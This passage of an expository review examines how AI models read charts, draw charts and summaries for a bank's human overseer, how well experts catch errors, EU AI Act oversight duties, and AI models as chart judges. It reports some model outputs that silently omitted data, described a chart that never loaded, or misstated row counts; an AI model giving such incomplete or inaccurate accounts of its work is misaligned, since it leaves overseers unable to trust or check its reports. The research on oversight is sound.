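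Newer models need the remedy less. GPT-5-mini got 53 percent of the misleading charts right with no correction. With the table-only method, accuracy was 9 points lower on misleading charts and 20 points lower on fair ones, but a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was answering from the table. GPT-5-mini might have done better answering from its own table, but Tonglet and colleagues didn't test that.

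### Perceptual steps instead of a table

*VisDoT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the chart as an image and splits the question into smaller ones. The model first answers questions about what is visible, then does any reasoning. For the bank's chart, it could answer "Which bar is the northern branch?" and "What value does it reach?", then the same two questions for the southern branch, and finally "What is the difference?" An overseer can check each step against the chart.

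The training questions cover four tasks: position and length, which both come from Cleveland and McGill's list, matching colours or patterns to a legend, and reading printed values. Lee and colleagues generated about 332,000 questions and answers on some 16,000 charts and used them to fine-tune small open models. They also compared kinds of training, using 7,400 examples for each, by testing the models on ChartQA and on their own test, VisDoTQA.

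| Training of InternVL2.5-4B | ChartQA | VisDoTQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 68.9% | 49.6% |
| Perceptual questions only | 81.9% | 45.8% |
| Perception-then-reasoning steps only | 83.0% | 63.6% |
| Both | 80.2% | 70.0% |

Splitting the question produced most of the gain on VisDoTQA and also helped slightly on ordinary photographs. The tasks based on human perception contributed less, and leaving out the length questions did not change the average.

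With the full training set, the model reached 76.5 percent on VisDoTQA, compared with 57.1 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the test questions, and Lee and colleagues accepted an answer as correct where GPT-4o and a Llama model agreed on it. The test may favour the trained model, because the same Llama model had written its training answers. On ChartQAPro, a harder public benchmark, the trained model averaged 34.5 percent and GPT-4o 37.7 percent. Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that their model surpasses GPT-4o on ChartQAPro, but it does so only on some question types.

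Lee and colleagues call the method human-like, but the term applies to the order of its steps, not to its errors. They left out angle, area and volume because people misjudge them, and they rewarded correct answers rather than the answers people would give. A model trained this way therefore has little opportunity to learn where an overseer will make mistakes.

### Should machines have their own charts?

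Keith-Norambuena objects to extraction for a different reason. He accepts that it often works best in practice, but argues that it leaves out the important question of whether some other kind of picture would suit models, perhaps one that no person would recognise as a chart. If models read human charts badly, this shows only that charts designed for people don't suit them. He proposes a separate field of machine-oriented visualization, with experiments on which designs models read best. He doesn't suggest design rules, because models change too quickly.

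Much of his evidence comes from models that newer ones have outperformed. He cites GPT-4o's low score on CharXiv, where newer models now score higher than people, and GPT-4's score on VLAT, which was higher than only 16 percent of people's scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet later answered 51 of VLAT's 53 questions correctly using Charts-of-Thought. He also cites GPT-4's weakness at looking up single values. On VLAT's questions of that kind, GPT-4o got 23 percent right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 92 percent.

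His claim that models make different errors from people has held up better, since the silhouette and contour-plot experiments found such differences in models from 2026. But different errors don't necessarily require different designs. Suppose people read 90 percent of bar charts and 80 percent of pie charts correctly, while a model reads 80 percent of the bar charts and 60 percent of the pie charts correctly and fails on entirely different charts from the ones people misread. Bar charts are still the better choice for both. Separate designs are worth the trouble only if the best design for the model is worse for people.

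In the results that Tonglet and colleagues collected, models averaged 7 percent on charts that misleadingly encode values as areas, where people scored 92 percent. Models did better than people on charts with two vertical axes, averaging 36 percent against 16 percent. These figures come from a handful of older charts, and people and models were not always tested on the same ones. A designer could avoid both problems for people and models by using bars on a single axis that starts at zero.

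Other evidence also supports using conventional charts. Redrawing misleading charts in Matplotlib's default style helped models, although that style was made for people. Li and colleagues gave models plain scatterplots along with the raw numbers. When the data had four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as accurate with the plot as without it. Keith-Norambuena cites this experiment as a sign that pictures can help machines. It shows that ordinary pictures made for people can help them, at least when the models have no code to analyse the numbers.

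Apart from accuracy, a shared chart also lets an overseer check the model's claims. If a model reports a sudden rise in March, an overseer with the same chart can check whether it shows one. If the model worked from an image that only machines can read, she has to trust it or ask another model. Li and colleagues write that charts for AI should also take human users into account, so that people can interpret the results. Das and colleagues warn that designers might start to favour AI readability over human comprehension, which would defeat the purpose of a chart.

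Sharing a chart also has a drawback, since an inverted axis could mislead both the overseer and the model. Giving the model the original data would protect it from this. Keith-Norambuena concedes that perhaps the strongest practical objection to his proposal is that this data is available, because most charts start as tables. The bank could give the model the data file for its calculations and the overseer's chart for everything else.

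### What a table leaves out

Even a perfect table has a limitation for oversight, because it omits the chart's axis range. On a line chart 500 pixels tall, the rise from 42 to 45 covers 30 pixels if the bank draws the axis from 0 to 50, and 250 pixels if it draws the axis from 40 to 46. Both charts produce the same table, so a model that receives only the table can't tell which one the board will see.

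The same applies to other aspects of appearance. A table of 300 branches doesn't show that their dots overlap into a single blob on the chart, or that one bright red dot draws attention away from a worse result nearby. A model working from such a table can get every value right and still have no basis for a warning about the chart.

A model that looks at the picture may have some of this information. Tonglet and colleagues showed 19 models four pairs of charts, each pair presenting the same data in a fair and a misleading design, and asked them to rate the size of a difference from 1 to 6. On average, the misleading design changed the models' ratings by about as much as it had changed people's in an earlier study. The change was statistically significant only for the two pairs with truncated axes, and four pairs are too few to establish a general pattern. A model given only a correct table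 would have received the same input for both designs, so the design could not have affected its rating. The bank wants this when the model does a calculation, but it would make the model useless for predicting the board's impression.

A specification preserves more than a table does, including the axis range, the colours and the order of the bars, but the model still has to work out what the chart looks like. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the code for bar charts, it missed most effects of the layout and got basic facts wrong. For stacked bars, 60 percent of its statements were false, mostly because it confused the group labels. A newer model may do better, especially if it runs the code and looks at the image.

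The bank could ask for two separate answers, one from the data and one from the picture alone, and have a program compare them. Separate runs are safer than a single prompt, since the models in Li's experiment almost never mentioned a conflict between the data and the picture. If the answer from the data is a 7 percent difference and the answer from the picture is a surge, the overseer knows to check the axis. If the answers agree, the chart may still mislead her, because the model may have read the axis correctly while she would judge by the bars.

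## Charts and summaries that AI prepares for a human overseer

Giving a model the data file avoids many reading errors, but the bank may then also let the model decide which rows to count, calculate the figures, draw the chart and write a summary. In most of the earlier examples, someone else had drawn the chart, so the overseer could use it to check the model's answer. Here she has to check the model's work against a chart that the model drew.

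Suppose the assistant forgets to count the rejections that customers have appealed. The northern branch wrongly rejected 42 applications, but the chart and the summary both show 30. The overseer compares the two, sees that they match, and approves the report. The match only shows that the assistant described its own chart correctly. To find the error, she would have to check the loan records or the code that produced the chart.

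*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, describes plots and tables as the most direct way for readers to inspect a claim. In the most common approach, a model writes plotting code, and the system runs it and revises it after looking at the image. This can catch a blank chart or overlapping labels, but it doesn't confirm that the chart shows the right data. In the bank's example, the code runs and the bars look normal.

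### Four levels of chart description

How much the overseer can check also depends on the kind of statement the summary makes. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, divided such statements into four levels to improve chart descriptions for blind readers. They based the levels on 2,147 sentences about 50 bar charts, line charts and scatter plots. The table applies the levels to a line chart of the bank's wrong rejections per month.

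| Level | Content | Example | Can the overseer check it from the chart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the chart is built | "The line shows wrong rejections per month, on an axis from 0 to 50." | Yes, by reading the labels |
| 2 | Statistics and comparisons | "Rejections were highest in November, at 44." | Yes, as precisely as she can read the axis |
| 3 | Trends and patterns | "Errors rose steadily, apart from a sharp drop in August." | Partly, since "steadily" and "sharp" are judgments |
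| 4 | Context and explanations | "Errors dropped in August because the bank changed its income check." | No, only that they dropped |

Lundgard and Satyanarayan call levels 1 and 2 perceiver-independent because software can generate statements at those levels from the chart's specification and data, without anyone looking at the chart. Levels 3 and 4 depend on who is looking and what they know. These levels don't exactly match what an overseer can check from the chart. The average of 300 dots is a level 2 fact, but she can only estimate it by eye. She may also agree that a rise is sharp when it only looks sharp because the axis starts at 40.

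Lundgard and Satyanarayan also asked 30 blind and 90 sighted readers to rank descriptions by usefulness. Both groups generally preferred the middle levels but disagreed sharply about the lowest and highest ones. A blind overseer can't check any of the four levels from the image, so the bank would have to give her the data as well.

### Twenty novices and ChatGPT

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people with no training in charts let ChatGPT make them. Each of the 20 participants did three tasks with a data file about films or cars. One task was to show a film investor which genres perform better. Participants could ask ChatGPT as many questions as they liked, and then wrote down three to five insights. Three researchers with experience in chart design examined all the prompts, charts and replies.

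The 60 sessions produced 178 charts (175 in an earlier version of the paper). The researchers rated 22 as unusable, meaning no interpretation was possible, and another 20 as less usable, meaning readers could learn little from them. ChatGPT did not point out the problem in any of these 42 charts. Fifty charts had truncated axes, although how much these mislead people depends on the chart and the question. Many of the other design flaws were minor, such as missing units or film budgets in scientific notation.

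ChatGPT misinterpreted 33 charts, or 19 percent of the total. Its error rate on the charts it interpreted was probably higher, because it described trends in only 53 charts and gave statistics or comparisons for only 9. It offered explanations from outside the data for 36 charts, such as linking changes in fuel efficiency to the oil crisis. It didn't give even a basic description of what the chart showed for about a third of the charts.

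ChatGPT therefore rarely made the factual statements that are easiest to check. In Lundgard and Satyanarayan's collection, people wrote about eight level 2 sentences for every ten at level 3. ChatGPT included level 2 content for fewer than two charts for every ten where it included level 3 content. The comparison is rough, because one study counted sentences and the other charts, and the people had instructions to go beyond the basics.

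The participants recorded 11 factually wrong insights. Ten were associated with poorly designed charts, and no participant had copied a wrong insight from ChatGPT's text. Proofreading the summaries would therefore not have prevented these errors.

Several participants said they didn't fully trust ChatGPT, especially with complicated charts. But Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data in all 60 sessions. In those, participants asked ChatGPT what equations it had used or how it had combined the values. That can reveal an unexpected calculation, but the answer comes from the system they were trying to check. Participants' average ratings were 3.7 out of 5 for confidence and 3.9 for satisfaction. Many trusted the charts because ChatGPT had followed their instructions or because the result looked clear, though neither shows that the data are right.

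Noticing a problem often didn't help either. Eight of nine attempts to repair an unusable chart failed, as did 11 of 16 attempts to remove visual clutter. One participant asked for a small adjustment to make a chart easier to read, and the new version was worse.

The paper names only ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid subscription, not the model behind it, so the error rates can't be assigned to a particular model. The participants were 18 to 30 years old, and 14 of the 20 were students. They worked with small files on everyday topics, and nothing depended on their answers. A bank's overseer knows her subject and is responsible for her decisions, so she may check more often. Lee and colleagues also didn't measure how well the participants read charts. Their study is good evidence that these failures occur, but not of how often they do in workplaces.

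### The same chart with averages and totals

Two participants in the film task got line charts that looked almost identical. Both showed film budgets and earnings over the years, but the lines had different patterns because ChatGPT had used the yearly average in one chart and the yearly total in the other.

Such a choice can even reverse a trend. Suppose the bank opens six new branches during the year.

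| Month | Branches | Average wrong rejections per branch | Total wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| December | 16 | 30 | 480 |

The average falls by 25 percent and the total rises by 20 percent. An assistant could plot either one under the title "Wrong rejections, January to December", and both charts would be correct. The average shows whether a typical branch is doing better, and the total shows how many applicants the system has harmed. If the line isn't labeled as an average or a total, an overseer could read every point correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

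A second reader of the same image wouldn't solve this problem, because a person and a model would both see a falling line and agree that errors are falling. Lee and colleagues also found that ChatGPT switched between totals, averages and medians from one session to another, so a bank that starts a new chat for each monthly report could get a different calculation each time. The bank could avoid this by approving the code once and reusing it every month.

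### Gemini and Claude on the same prompts

Lee and colleagues also gave the opening prompt of each session to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often each kind of content appeared in the responses to the 60 prompts.

| Content of the response | ChatGPT | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the chart is built (level 1) | 41 | 36 | 2 |
| Statistics and comparisons (level 2) | 6 | 56 | 46 |
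| Trends and patterns (level 3) | 21 | 55 | 45 |
| Context and explanations (level 4) | 18 | 21 | 26 |
| Reasons for a design or analysis choice | 4 | 15 | 5 |

Gemini and Claude stated facts much more often than ChatGPT, which gives an overseer more to check. Neither produced an unusable chart. Gemini's charts averaged 0.7 design flaws and Claude's averaged 1.1, compared with 2.5 for ChatGPT's. Gemini was the most likely to explain its choices, but did so for only a quarter of the prompts.

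Claude sometimes left out data, such as genres with very few films or a year with only five cars, and never disclosed this. There can be good reasons to exclude such data, but a reader can't notice a missing dot unless she knows it should be there. In other cases, Claude described the slope of a chart that had failed to load, an error an overseer would catch immediately.

Claude often placed summary figures above its charts, and these helped the researchers find some mistakes because the figures and the charts didn't always match. In one response, Claude reported analysing 719 films from a file with 709 rows. The bank could similarly have a separate program print the number of applications in the file next to the number in the chart. In the example with the missing appeals, the two numbers would differ.

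This comparison had no human participants and covered only the first response to each prompt. It shows that the problems aren't unique to ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether people would notice more of them with another model.

### What people take away and what models predict

An assistant that writes a summary decides what the overseer will pay attention to. If it could predict what she would conclude from the chart alone, it could correct a likely misunderstanding or point out something she would miss. Wang and colleagues tested this ability in their bar chart experiment, where models mostly missed the effect of the bars' arrangement. They also checked whether the three most common kinds of comparison in people's takeaways were the three most common in the models' predictions. The table shows the overlap and the share of predicted takeaways that were true of the chart.

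| Arrangement | Overlap, without an example | Overlap, with an example | True takeaways, without an example | True takeaways, with an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two panels side by side | 83% | 100% | 68% | 70% |
| Two panels, one above the other | 67% | 100% | 57% | 73% |
| Both groups of bars in one panel | 33% | 33% | 80% | 65% |
| Stacked bars | 67% | 67% | 22% | 52% |

The example was a similar chart with about 150 takeaways written by people. With it, the model identified the three most common comparisons for two arrangements. But for the panels one above the other, its overall mix of comparisons moved further from the human mix, so getting the top three right doesn't mean a model predicts readers well.

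The models' predictions were also less varied. People's takeaways covered ten kinds of comparison per arrangement on average, while the models' covered about six without an example and eight with one. An overseer who relies on a model's summary may miss some comparisons she would have made herself.

*Write, Rank, or Rate* (2025) compared several ways of finding out what people conclude from charts and also tried them on GPT-4o. GPT-4o resembled people most when it rated how noticeable a given conclusion was. The conclusions it wrote itself were largely inaccurate and lacked variety. Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, particularly on accuracy.

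An AI that summarizes a chart accurately still has to choose which of several supported conclusions to report. *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations* (Chan, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding such cases. A model answers the same question about a chart in the roles of different people, and other models then label each pair of statements as compatible, about different aspects of the chart, or opposed. For the bank's chart, one role might conclude that the southern branch has the most errors and another that the branches differ little. Both conclusions are true, but they could lead the board to different decisions.

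Chan and colleagues present these answers as prompts for further inspection, not as predictions of what real readers will conclude. The models that label the pairs also see only text, so they can't check whether a statement is true of the chart. The system would mainly help an overseer see that a report's summary is one of several reasonable ones.

### Do experts catch the errors?

No published study appears to have measured how many errors experts catch in AI-written chart summaries. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of AI output, usually with errors that researchers planted.

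*EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors in its ratings and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ones. They caught 29 percent of ratings that were 2 points off and 55 percent of those 4 points off. They rarely changed their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI was wrong.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reviews how often people catch errors in clinical documents. In one experiment, physicians found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and they noticed missing information about as often as false statements. In another, clinicians who had the source document next to the text found about half of the omissions. The experiments used different tasks, so the source document may not explain the higher rate. Still, an overseer would need the loan data to have a chance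 of noticing the missing appeals.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that scientists who assessed AI-written reviews of research papers caught some errors of this kind. Their comments list invented quotations and overlooked supplementary material, and one expert used a supplementary figure to show what the AI reviewer had missed. But we can't tell from these comments how many errors the scientists failed to catch. Lee and colleagues also cite research in which experienced analysts had difficulty checking AI-assisted data analyses, so the problem isn't limited to novices.

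Suppose the bank receives 240 charts with summaries a year, and 24 of the summaries contain an error. An overseer as accurate as the experts in the *EduPanel* experiment would catch about 11 of the errors, miss 13, and object to about 22 of the 216 correct summaries. Two-thirds of her objections would be mistaken, so she could easily learn to ignore her doubts.

Software can help overseers check a summary by linking its sentences to the chart. In *ChartInsighter* (2025), a system that writes summaries of time-series charts, readers can point at a sentence to highlight the part of the chart it describes. They can then see more easily whether the sentence contradicts the chart, but the highlighting can't reveal an error that appears in both.

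*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which ninety online participants judged statements from an AI data analysis. Some statements contained planted errors. Either the statement misinterpreted the result of correct code, or the code lacked a filter, so the result was wrong too. A third of the participants saw citations for the statements, a third saw the code, and a third saw no explanation. Participants tended to consider statements more accurate when they came with citations, although the researchers had expected the citations to expose wrong statements because they highlighted inconsistencies. The added trust is useful if the statements are true, but an overseer could also take the mere presence of a citation as a reason not to check it.

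### The arithmetic of checking

An overseer catches fewer of a model's errors if she tends to make the same ones. Suppose the model misreads 10 percent of charts and she misreads 20 percent. If their errors are independent, she misreads 20 percent of the charts that the model gets wrong, so both misread 2 percent of all charts (0.1 × 0.2). If she misreads every chart that the model misreads, both are wrong on 10 percent. The table shows these cases and two others for 1,000 charts.

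| Share of the model's errors that she also makes | Both wrong | Only the model wrong | Only she wrong | Charts on which exactly one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 20% (independent) | 20 | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The model's accuracy is 90 percent and hers is 80 percent in every row. She could catch 80 of the model's 100 errors if their errors were independent, but none if their errors overlapped completely. With complete overlap, whenever only one of them was wrong, it would be her. Agreement can also be misleading, because the last column shows that the bank would see the fewest conflicts in the case where she is least useful as a check.

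The numbers in the second column are upper limits on the errors that could go unnoticed. When she and the model are both wrong, they may still give different answers, which would lead her to look again.

The table also assumes that she reads every chart herself before she sees the model's answer. If she checks only some of the charts, chosen at random, the expected number of errors she catches is:

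errors caught = model's errors × share of charts checked × (1 − share of those errors she also makes)

If an overseer checks 5 percent of the charts, and her errors are independent of the model's so that she catches 80 percent of the errors in the charts she checks, she would catch 4 errors out of 100 (100 × 0.05 × 0.8). At that rate, it hardly matters whether her errors resemble the model's. The novices tried to verify the data only three times in 60 sessions, so for people like them, the first improvement would be to get them to check the data.

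When people do check, the catch rates of 25 to 44 percent in the experiments with physicians and teaching experts would fall between the last two rows of the table. The participants may have missed errors because they didn't look closely, rather than because they would have made the same mistakes themselves. They also saw the AI's output first, which can create shared errors. An overseer who reads "errors surged in the south" first will probably look for a surge in the chart. The bank could keep her reading more independent by showing her the chart first and the summary only after she has written down her own conclusion.

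None of this helps with a chart drawn from the wrong data, like the one with the missing appeals, because she and the model can both read it correctly and still be misled.

Shared errors make the reader a weaker check on the model, but they are still useful for testing charts before they go to the board, as long as the bank knows the correct values. With complete overlap, the model's errors identify half of her 200 errors in advance, while independent errors don't help predict hers.

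The bank could avoid this trade-off by using one model to write the report and another, with more human-like errors, to test the charts.

### The EU's oversight duty

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act will require companies to give the people overseeing high-risk AI systems what they need "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", as appropriate and proportionate. The overseers must also be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

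These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The December 2027 date would probably apply to the bank's system, since Annex III includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness.

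Article 14 doesn't mention charts. If a separate assistant draws the chart for the monthly report, whether the chart counts as an output of the loan system is debatable. But the overseer also has to be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, and she depends on the chart for that whether or not it counts as an output.

The article also doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. The bank could measure how many she catches by occasionally planting known errors in her reports, such as a missing filter, an average labelled as a total, or a summary that reverses a trend. It would have to include both small and large errors, and correct them before the report reached the board.

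## AI as judge of charts and as substitute for human viewers

Planted errors test the overseer, but the bank may also want to check its charts before they reach her. Asking 20 colleagues about every chart would take too long, so the bank might use a vision-language model instead. The model could serve as a judge, rating a chart or choosing between two versions, or as a substitute viewer, answering questions about the chart in place of a board member. A good judge applies the same standards people would, while a good substitute gives the answers people would give, including the wrong ones.

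### How an AI judge scores a chart

Suppose the bank's assistant has drawn a bar chart of wrong rejections at ten branches. A program sends the judge the image, the original request and a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each). The judge awards points and gives its reasons. If the total is too low, the program passes the reasons back to the assistant, which changes its code and redraws the chart.

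Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DV-World*, use rubrics like this to test AI systems on chart tasks taken from real spreadsheets and code. The rubric score is the number of points awarded divided by the number available. The bank's rubric could look like this:

| Criterion | Points available | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all ten branches | 4 | 4 |
| Vertical axis starts at 0 | 3 | 3 |
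| Branches sorted by number of errors | 2 | 0 |
| Title names the month | 1 | 1 |

The chart scores 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. For some tasks, DV-World averages this score with the share of values that match a correct table. If nine of the ten branches have the right value, the final score is 85 percent. A program compares the values, so it can catch errors that no judge could see in the image. A chart that leaves out the appealed rejections could get full marks from the judge and still fail this check, if someone has prepared the correct table. Good rubrics also take work, and Meng's experts spent about six hours on each one for several kinds of task.

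A system can also give the judge a smaller role. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VisPuzzle*, built a program that combines several charts into one graphic. It tries many layouts and looks for the one with the highest total:

total = 0.3 × task relevance + 0.5 × perceptual effectiveness + 0.2 × aesthetic coherence

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. Formulas calculate the first two from checks such as whether the graphic contains the requested facts and whether related charts are close together. Gemini 3 Flash rates only the last part, which covers how well colours, fonts and styles match, so its rating can change the total by at most 0.2.

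Feedback from a poor judge can make charts worse. In *VISJUDGE-BENCH*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connected three judges to MatPlotAgent, a system that revises its charts in response to feedback. They tested the system with each of seven models drawing the charts. Without feedback, the charts scored between about 50 and 68 points.

| Judge | Average change in score | Models whose charts improved |
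|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.4 | 1 of 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.6 | 3 of 7 |
| VisJudge (Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on human ratings) | +6.1 | 7 of 7 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the untrained judges' less useful feedback to their overly high scores. On a five-point scale, people gave charts an average of 3.1, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave them 3.9, with most of its scores close to 4. It gave 3.67 to a chaotic treemap that people had rated 1.67, and described the legend as clear. A judge that rates nearly every chart highly can't show the assistant what to fix. The gains from the trained judge may be partly circular, because Meng and colleagues list MatPlotAgent's own benchmark among those scored by an AI judge. Another model may therefore have rated the revised charts higher than people would.

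### Agreement with people

AI judges agree with people most closely in two studies with detailed rubrics. In DV-World, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a weighted kappa (Cohen's kappa with partial credit for near misses) of 0.82 with human raters on 210 tasks, compared with 0.90 between people. The other four judges scored between 0.78 and 0.82.

*SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on scientific images, such as renderings of molecules and air flows. The judge received the system's image, a correct image and an expert's rubric, and scored each criterion from 0 to 10. Three judges' scores had correlations of 0.76 to 0.81 with the experts' average, and typically differed from it by about 1.5 to 1.7 points. Before this comparison, Ai and colleagues removed the 2 of their 12 experts whose scores differed most from the others'. This made the average more reliable but left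 out some real disagreement between experts.

Agreement is lower in the two studies of broader judgments. Xie's team collected ratings for 3,090 charts and dashboards from the web. The correlation with people's overall scores was only 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for GPT-4o, the best untrained model. In the VisPuzzle experiment, 20 people compared pairs of graphics and chose the better one based on relevance, clarity and looks. GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority on 60 percent of the 60 pairs and Gemini 3 Flash on 58 percent.

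| Study | What the judge received | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | chart and detailed rubric | weighted kappa of 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Ai and colleagues | image, detailed rubric and correct image | correlation of 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Xie and colleagues, untrained models | chart and six questions about quality | correlation of 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues | graphic, task and broad criteria | same choice as the majority on 58 to 60% of pairs |

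### Is taste harder to judge than fact?

The table suggests that models can check facts about a chart but don't share people's taste. Similarly, Ai's team observed that their judges agreed with experts most when a criterion was explicit and visible, such as whether a structure had the right colour, and less when it concerned overall quality.

Xie's six questions allow a better test, because the same models and people answered all of them. These are the average correlations with people for the 12 untrained models:

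| Question | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Is the chart easy to read? | 0.41 |
| Is the design original? | 0.41 |
| Does the chart reveal patterns in the data? | 0.36 |
| Does the chart represent its values faithfully? | 0.30 |
| Do the colours work together? | 0.22 |
| Is the layout balanced? | 0.18 |

The question about faithfulness ranks fourth, well behind originality, although we would expect it to rank first if facts were easier to judge than taste. The models' scores also differed more from people's on faithfulness (by about 1.0 points) than on the three questions about looks (about 0.75). These results don't support Xie and colleagues' description of faithfulness as relatively strong and aesthetics as the hardest area.

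The human ratings may be part of the problem. The raters didn't have the data behind the charts, so they could assess only whether a chart looked faithful. Many people overlook distorted axes, so a judge that noticed one would appear to disagree with them.

The studies also differ in ways unrelated to whether models read charts as people do. A judge given a correct image can compare the chart against it. AI systems still fail many tasks in DV-World and SciVisAgentBench, and any judge can easily mark down a missing line or an empty chart. Most charts on the web are at least adequate, and correlations tend to be lower when quality varies less. In VisPuzzle, the same system made both graphics in each pair, and people compared them side by side while the models rated each one separately.

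A specific method does seem to help. VisPuzzle's formula agreed with the majority on 80 percent of the pairs, clearly more than either model. With only 60 pairs, these percentages have a margin of error of 10 to 12 points, and Wang and colleagues chose the formula's weights by trying many combinations. Training on human ratings helps too. VisJudge, trained this way, had an overall correlation with people of 0.69, but only 0.39 on colour.

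The type of question probably explains part of the difference between the studies, but dividing questions into fact and taste is too simple. A better experiment would give people and models the same charts twice, once with a detailed rubric and once with the question "Which is better?" It would also report how often one person agrees with the rest, since 60 percent may not be far below that rate.

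### Do judges prefer their own charts?

An AI judge might favour charts that it or another model from the same developer drew. Ai's team chose Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge because it had drawn none of the charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from Anthropic, had drawn some of them, but a second judge, from OpenAI, produced similar overall results.

DV-World's results allow a more direct check, because judges from Google and OpenAI scored systems built on both companies' models.

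| Judge | Score of Gemini 3 Pro | Score of GPT-5.2 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 43.7 | 39.1 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 42.3 | 38.7 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 41.6 | 38.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 45.4 | 42.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 44.5 | 40.8 | 3.7 |

Gemini's average lead was 3.7 points with Google's judges and 3.6 with OpenAI's, so there is almost no sign of favouritism. Two of the judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored their own work. Both scored Gemini 2.5 Pro higher, by similar margins (0.9 points from GPT-4.1 and 1.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro).

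This is reassuring for a bank that uses detailed rubrics, which leave little room for favouritism. In some tasks, a program also determined half of the score. Asking a judge only to pick the better of two charts leaves more room for favouritism. Neither study had a judge choose between its own chart and a better one drawn by a person, so a bank whose analysts also draw charts should test this separately.

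### Ten people, five models and 24 pairs of charts

Often every candidate chart is acceptable, and people prefer different ones. Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) studied such cases in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*. A language model drew hundreds of charts from real data sets, and one of the researchers selected 24 pairs without obvious flaws. The two charts in each pair answered the same question in different ways.

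Ten volunteers first rated each chart in a pair for readability, precision and looks. They then saw the two side by side and chose chart A, chart B or "equal". Five models received the same question, images and rating scales. Each model judged every pair ten times, with a setting that allows its answers to vary.

Bakshi and colleagues treat disagreement between people as information, so they compare how the votes are spread as well as which chart wins. They measure the spread with entropy, where p is the share of votes for each option:

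entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p)

If six people choose A, three choose B and one chooses "equal", the entropy is about 1.3 bits. If a model chooses A in all ten runs, its entropy is 0. With three options, entropy is highest when the votes are spread evenly, at about 1.58 bits.

Entropy measures certainty, but it doesn't show whether the model prefers the same chart as the panel. For that, the study uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of votes have the same shares and 1 when they have no option in common:

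divergence = entropy of the averaged votes − average of the two entropies

In the example, averaging the panel's shares with the model's gives 80, 15 and 5 percent, with an entropy of 0.884. Subtracting the average of the two separate entropies, 0.648, gives a divergence of 0.236. The table shows other cases in which the model always chooses A.

| Panel's votes for A, B and "equal" | Panel's entropy | Divergence from the model |
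|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9, 1, 0 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 1, 9, 0 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

Ten votes are a noisy sample, so even a perfect predictor of people's preferences would not match the panel exactly. Bakshi and colleagues therefore simulated a predictor that draws ten votes from the panel's estimated preferences. It was more certain than the panel on an average of 11 of the 24 pairs.

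| Model | Average divergence | Typical extra certainty, in bits | Pairs on which it was more certain than the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated predictor | about 0.07 | 0.02 | 11 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.90 | 21 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.29 | 0.90 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 24 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.16 | 0.19 | 15 |

Phi-4 came closest to the panel, but it named the wrong chart type or none at all in 57 percent of its responses. Its varied answers therefore probably reflect error rather than an accurate model of people's tastes.

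The other four models were far more certain than the panel. But ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. A participant who always gave the same answer would also have an entropy of 0 and would look overconfident on every pair that divided the panel. The study therefore shows that running one model ten times is no substitute for asking ten people, but not that models are more rigid than individual people. If a chart-making tool relies on one of these models to judge designs, it may never show a design that three in ten readers prefer.

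The divergence has a similar limitation. A model that always gave the same answer to a given pair, and agreed with just over half of the panel on every pair, would score about 0.29. Some participants might score no better. Comparing each participant with the other nine, as Athreya and Malladi did with their silhouettes, would show whether the models fall outside the human range.

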